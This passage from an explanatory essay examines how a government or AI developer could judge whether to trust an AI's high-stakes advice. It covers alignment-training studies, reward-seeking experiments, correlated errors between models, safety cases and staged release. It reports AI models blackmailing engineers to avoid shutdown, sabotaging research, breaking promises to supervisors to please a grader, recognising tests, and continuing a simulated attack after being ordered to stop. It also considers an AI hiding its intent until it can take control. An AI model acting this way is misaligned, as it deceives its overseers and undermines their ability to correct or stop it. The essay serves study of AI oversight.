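Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost if the AI behaves well afterwards, k is the number of decisions it makes before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The formula leaves out a constant factor. Suppose one bad answer costs at most $100 and retraining takes effect after 100 answers. The limit on total loss is then $10 million over a million answers, or $10 per answer, and $100 million over 100 million answers, or $1 per answer. The limit per answer keeps shrinking because the limit on total loss grows more slowly than the number of answers.

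With a single decision, T is 1 and the limit is at least as large as everything at stake, so the formula gives no guarantee. The freighter crisis and the release of an AI that could take over are both decisions of this kind. Christiano divides the alignment problem into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. He chose to work on the low-stakes part first because he could define it more precisely.

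The formula has not been proved for today's AI systems. Mathematicians have proved a limit of this kind for simpler learning problems, and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. He also assumes that the AIs can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. So developers can't label a deployment low-stakes just because each task is small. An AI that answers customer complaints but has unrestricted access to the company's computers could do something that later training couldn't reverse.

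Low stakes do not guarantee safety even when that assumption holds. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days and arrives in tiny pieces. If people can't understand what the AIs are doing, they may accept each piece and still end up with a terrible outcome.

### Does alignment training carry over?

Some experiments now measure how well alignment carries over between quite different situations, though none can include the first critical deployment itself. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

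| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

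(Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads.)

The advice training is the most encouraging result. Its examples were ordinary conversations in which a person asked for help with a dilemma, while in the tests the AI itself faced the dilemma and could act on its decision. The training still carried over to the tests, and it used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of training scenarios that resembled them. The resulting model also had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour on a separate automated assessment.

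Training on scenarios like the blackmail test made the test less useful as a warning. Kutasov and colleagues found that this training reduced misbehaviour in those scenarios but not on a separate assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with newer methods. A developer that looked only at the blackmail test would have missed that difference.

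Training on a different kind of text also generalized to new situations. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

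These findings are evidence against the view that alignment training only teaches a model to pass the tests it practised on. Kutasov and colleagues show that training a model to give thoughtful answers can improve its conduct, although good answers didn't guarantee good conduct in the replay of the Mythos 5 incident.

These results are much weaker evidence about the critical try. The training carried over from conversations to fictional dilemmas, but the model could not have disempowered anyone in either. Kutasov and colleagues write that their models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. They also acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

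One step in preparing the advice examples had a model rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left that step out, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. They learned how much the step mattered by training a model without it, and they can't fully explain why some of their methods work. A developer that left out an equally important step at the critical try would not be able to compare the results and try again.

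### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A model can also behave well because it expects a reward. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores what the model does. A model that cares about the developers' intentions and one that cares only about the grader will behave identically unless the grader's scores conflict with what the developers want. This resembles the problem of the honest trustee and the patient thief, except that the model need not have any plan to steal.

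In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. A model that ignored the grader's preferences would have no reason to break its promise more often when it believed the grader favoured finishing the task.

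The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the instructions, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. Training on documents changes what the model believes without making the test as obvious.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

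| Version of o3 | Promise broken if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version looks more honest than the earlier one when it believes the grader rewards honesty, and much less honest when it believes the opposite. An evaluator who tested it only when it held the first belief would have seen a 9% rate of broken promises and might have concluded that more training had made it more trustworthy.

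Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so a gap of 78 points can't be due to chance. The models' tendency to side with the grader also grew during the run on average across 14 sets of coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. In a separate experiment on the openly available model gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

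This gives developers a reason to doubt that good behaviour will carry over. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which follows the grader has nothing to follow without one. If it was pleasing the grader only to protect some other goal, it has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect that goal. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could be in that position.

Reward-seeking might also help explain why Anthropic's training on test-like scenarios carried over so poorly, since a model could learn which behaviour earns approval in those scenarios without changing its goals. But a model could also learn a narrow habit without reasoning about graders. Kutasov and colleagues didn't run an experiment to distinguish these explanations, and they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for rewards.

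The o3 versions tested had no safety training, which developers add before release, so the results do not show what a released model would do. They also don't show that a reward-seeking AI would try to take over. Højmark and colleagues changed which behaviour the model expected a grader to reward, but in both conditions it believed a grader existed. Without one, the model might fall back on harmless habits from its training, pursue some other goal, or try to gain control of whatever produces the rewards. The 9% rate of broken promises when the model expected a grader to reward honesty is compatible with all three.

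## Combining the evidence and deciding how much to trust the AI

A government or developer that has tried all of these methods still won't know for certain whether the AI is right. It has to decide how much confidence is enough, work out how much it has, and then act, wait or find a way to make a mistake less harmful.

### The break-even threshold

Suppose the government in the freighter crisis would gain G by intercepting if the AI's advice is right and lose L if it is wrong. It measures both against letting the freighter pass. If the chance that the advice is right is p, interception has an expected value of

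pG − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(L + G). When the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. When the loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. The loss might be that much larger if the navy would stop one shipment of missiles but could start a war. Here p is the government's own probability that the advice is right, and the AI's stated confidence is only one piece of evidence for estimating it.

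The threshold also depends on how bad it would be to do nothing. Suppose officials realise that the missiles would endanger far more ships than they had assumed, and G triples. The loss is then only 33 times the gain, and the threshold falls to 97.1%. Some people would put the loss from releasing an AI that might take control at a million times the gain or more. At a million, the threshold would be about 99.9999%, and by the zero-failure rule, supporting a failure rate that low would take about three million clean, representative tests.

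### When three findings count as one

Suppose the government starts with odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability, that the advice to intercept is right. It then gets three favourable findings: another AI model also recommends interception, a set of role-plays ends without shooting, and a panel of analysts finds no flaw in the reasoning. Each finding is three times as likely if the advice is right as if it is wrong.

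If the findings are independent, the government can multiply the ratios. The odds become 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 108 to 1, a probability of 99.1%, which is just enough. But suppose the model, the role-players and the analysts all relied on one intelligence report that the frigate's captain needs permission to fire. Their findings then repeat the same information, so the government can count them only once. The odds become 4 × 3, or 12 to 1, a probability of 92.3%, which is not enough.

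Most real cases lie in between. The government has to ask how likely each new finding is, given the ones it already has. Suppose the role-plays would end peacefully 90% of the time if the advice is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. If the advice is wrong and another model has already made the same mistake, the cause may be something in the briefing that also misleads the role-players. They might then end the game peacefully 60% of the time, so a peaceful ending would favor the advice by only 1.5 to 1, instead of 3 to 1.

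| Overlap between the findings | What each finding is worth | Final odds | Chance the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3 and 3 | 108 to 1 | 99.1% |
| Slight | 3, 2.8 and 2.8 | 94 to 1 | 98.9% |
| Considerable | 3, 1.5 and 1.5 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| Complete | 3, 1 and 1 | 12 to 1 | 92.3% |

Even a slight overlap between the findings puts the advice below the threshold. If the findings are independent, the odds are 108 to 1 and interception has an expected gain of about 0.08 G. With a large overlap, the odds fall to 12 to 1 and interception has an expected loss of about 6.7 G. A government that wrongly treats the findings as independent would therefore expect a small gain while facing an average loss about eighty times as large.

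### Asking more than one model

The cheapest second opinion comes from another AI model. Its agreement adds less evidence the more often the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

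In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would explain part of this agreement, but a government that sees only the answers can be misled whatever the explanation. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which model to believe.

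Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If k votes have an average correlation of φ, their effective sample size is

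k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The nine models are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding any number of models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.59, on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 small models are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

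Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous verdicts. The odds that a unanimous verdict was right were about 10 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1. People disagreed about some of the items, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, but differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

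Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose model A accepts 10% of false claims and model B accepts 5%. They would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and 5% if A made every mistake that B makes. With a correlation of 0.26, they would both accept 2.2%.

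Correlated errors make B's agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose B accepts 95% of true claims, whether or not A has accepted them. If the errors were independent, B would accept 5% of the false claims that A accepted, so its agreement would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 95/5, or 19. With a correlation of 0.26, B accepts 22% of those false claims, so its agreement multiplies the odds by 95/22, or about 4.3.

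Gorbett and colleagues measured that correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. It was 0.36 between models from the same family. Yet pairing models from different families barely reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for models from different families.

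A government can catch some shared errors without knowing the truth. If two models both accept "the captain needs permission to fire" and also both accept "the captain does not need permission to fire", they have accepted the same false claim, because one of the two statements must be false. But if both accept only the false statement, the government can't tell from their answers that they are wrong.

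Asking the same model again adds almost no evidence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected items such as computer programs and mathematical solutions. Taking the majority of three answers from the same model hardly reduced its errors. The errors of openly available models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6, on a scale that treats each vote as the result of a hidden score. In the paper's simplest mathematical model, if every voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote would still be wrong about 14% of the time even with infinitely many voters.

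They also tested stricter voting rules, which make sense when a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection. Setting the required number of approvals according to how much worse it is reduced average losses by about 13% compared with majority voting. Allowing for shared errors as well brought the reduction to about 16%. But none of their tests was nearly as lopsided as the freighter decision. They weighted a wrong approval by how many times worse it is than a wrong rejection, multiplied by the odds that an item is bad. Their highest weight was 4, while the freighter's is 99/4, or about 25. The combined evidence must multiply the odds by this same factor to raise them from 4:1 to 99:1.

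Even a rule that requires every model to approve fails when all of them are wrong. Correlations between pairs of models do not show how often this happens. Suppose three models each get half of a set of questions wrong, and the questions fall into four equal groups. In the first case, each model fails alone on one group, and all three fail on the remaining group. In the second case, each pair of models fails together on one group, and no model fails on the remaining group. The correlation between any two models is zero in both cases, but all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

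*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and finds a similar gap in practice. All 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. That is 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations, although with so few problems the true rate could be between 3% and 8%.

Choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models write by measuring how well their responses compress together. Panels of five models chosen for variety on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than other panels of similar ability.

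These studies used questions with known answers, but shared errors could be more common in a crisis because every model would work from the same intelligence. The government would probably learn more from one new observation, such as a photograph of the freighter's deck, than from running a tenth model on the same file.

### Assurance cases

A final figure such as 108 to 1 doesn't show why people chose the numbers used to calculate it. An *assurance case* sets out those reasons. It contains a claim, the evidence for it, an argument connecting the two, and a record of doubts, called *defeaters*. A *safety case* is an assurance case for a claim about safety. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the claim is that an AI system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British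 nuclear industry in 1965.

Part of a case for following the AI's advice about the freighter might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The freighter is carrying missiles | The AI identified the cargo correctly in 300 past inspections | This ship resembles the ones in those inspections | Those crews had no reason to hide missiles |
| The frigate's captain will contact headquarters before firing | An intelligence report describes the captain's orders | Captains usually follow standing orders | The orders may have changed since the report |
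| The advice does not depend on irrelevant details | It stayed the same when testers reworded the briefing | Advice that survives rewording probably depends on the facts | The AI may have recognised the test |

If the government needs all three claims to be true and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is between 85% and 95%, depending on how likely they are to be false together. Officials can therefore see from the table that this chance is well short of 99%, and which doubts they would have to resolve to get closer.

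Some AI developers now require such arguments before important decisions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before Google releases a model that has reached one of these levels, an internal governance body must review a safety case and find the remaining risk acceptable. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the rule also covers high-risk uses within Google.

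Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out its evidence, safeguards and reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. The company published the first report in February 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on developing the method for making this kind of argument. It began sketching safety cases for future models in 2024 and has published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

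The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers usually want the system to pass. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes writing one as motivated reasoning, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) links confirmation bias in assurance cases to severe accidents. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

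Confidence scores can make the problem worse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate them to create an illusion of rigour. For example, officials who want to intercept the freighter could raise the score from 92% to 99% just by calling the three findings independent.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism applies to "paper safety", in which a developer writes a case to justify a finished product. In established safety engineering, the work starts during design and continues until the system goes out of use, so engineers can still change the system when they find a hazard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends appointing people to find gaps in the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests that they write a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. *Defeater Cards* adds that anyone who dismisses a doubt should record why, so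 that reviewers can check the reason.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) shows what such opponents can find. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Its argument was that a model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

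The reviewers objected that people have caused enormous harm without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out faulty orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case meets it and is enough to challenge the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

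The reviewers found important gaps despite having little contact with Google DeepMind, so outsiders can do this even with limited access. But Google had released the model before the reviewers published their review, and they couldn't tell whether the safety case had influenced the release. Objections protect against a bad decision only if decision-makers have to answer them first. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report but does not yet require them to finish before the company's board reviews it.

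### Making the decision less final

A government can also lower the threshold by reducing what it would lose if the AI is wrong. The navy could start with a reversible step, such as following the freighter and asking its captain to accept an inspection. If the possible loss from this step is only 3 times the possible gain, the threshold is 75%, and the government's starting odds of 4 to 1 (80%) are enough without more evidence. However, this step is less likely to stop the missiles, because the captain can refuse the inspection.

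This approach fails if the step is harder to reverse than it looks. The navy can recall its ship, but by then the rival may have sent a second frigate. The means of reversing the step can also break down, as when an update to Viking 1 cut the radio link that engineers needed to repair the lander.

A developer can release an AI in stages, beginning with a few trusted testers. Google notes that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones, but most people then wait longer for the benefits. Staging fails when the danger appears only at full scale. A fault that affects one request in 10 million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the first 100,000 requests. An AI that is waiting for a real opportunity to take control may also behave well at every earlier stage.

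Delay is worthwhile if it brings information that could change the decision. Suppose a reconnaissance flight would support the AI's advice 95% of the time if the advice is right and 1% of the time if it is wrong. If the government waits for the flight and intercepts only when the result is favourable, the expected value is

0.8 × 0.95 × G − 0.2 × 0.01 × 99G,

or about 0.56 G. Letting the freighter pass is worth zero, and intercepting immediately has an expected loss of 19 G. The cost of waiting is that the freighter may reach port first. If there is a 30% chance of that, waiting is still worth about 0.39 G. But the calculation fails if interception becomes more dangerous in the meantime, for example because the freighter comes within range of the rival's coastal guns.

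For an AI developer, the consequences of delay depend partly on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It does not promise more because, if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. That danger is real, but if every developer follows the same reasoning, none is committed to waiting when competition is closest. Anthropic therefore favours outside bodies that would judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

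The government could also limit what the AI may decide. It might let the AI identify ships and recommend actions but give it no connection to the weapons. This would slow the response, and people may overrule good advice. The limit fails if the AI controls the information that people use. For example, an AI that selects which radar tracks and messages ministers see could largely determine their decision. Withholding the password or the physical connection is safer than relying on instructions alone, since Mythos 5 continued its simulated attack in 3 of 25 runs after an explicit order not to.

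Finally, officers can write down their own estimates before they see the AI's advice. Suppose the AI puts the chance of fighting at 10%. If officers read this first and then estimate 12%, they may have adjusted the AI's figure, whereas an estimate of 12% written down beforehand is separate evidence. If they wrote down 40%, somebody should find out why before the navy acts. Over many smaller decisions, the government could also use these records to compare the officers' errors with the AI's.

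The method takes staff time, which is scarce when a freighter is nine hours from port, and some of that time will go to disagreements in which the officers turn out to be wrong. The method fails if the officers were briefed from a summary the AI wrote, or if they and the AI relied on the same outdated report about the captain's orders. The officers' agreement with the AI would then add little evidence, even though they had never seen its estimate.
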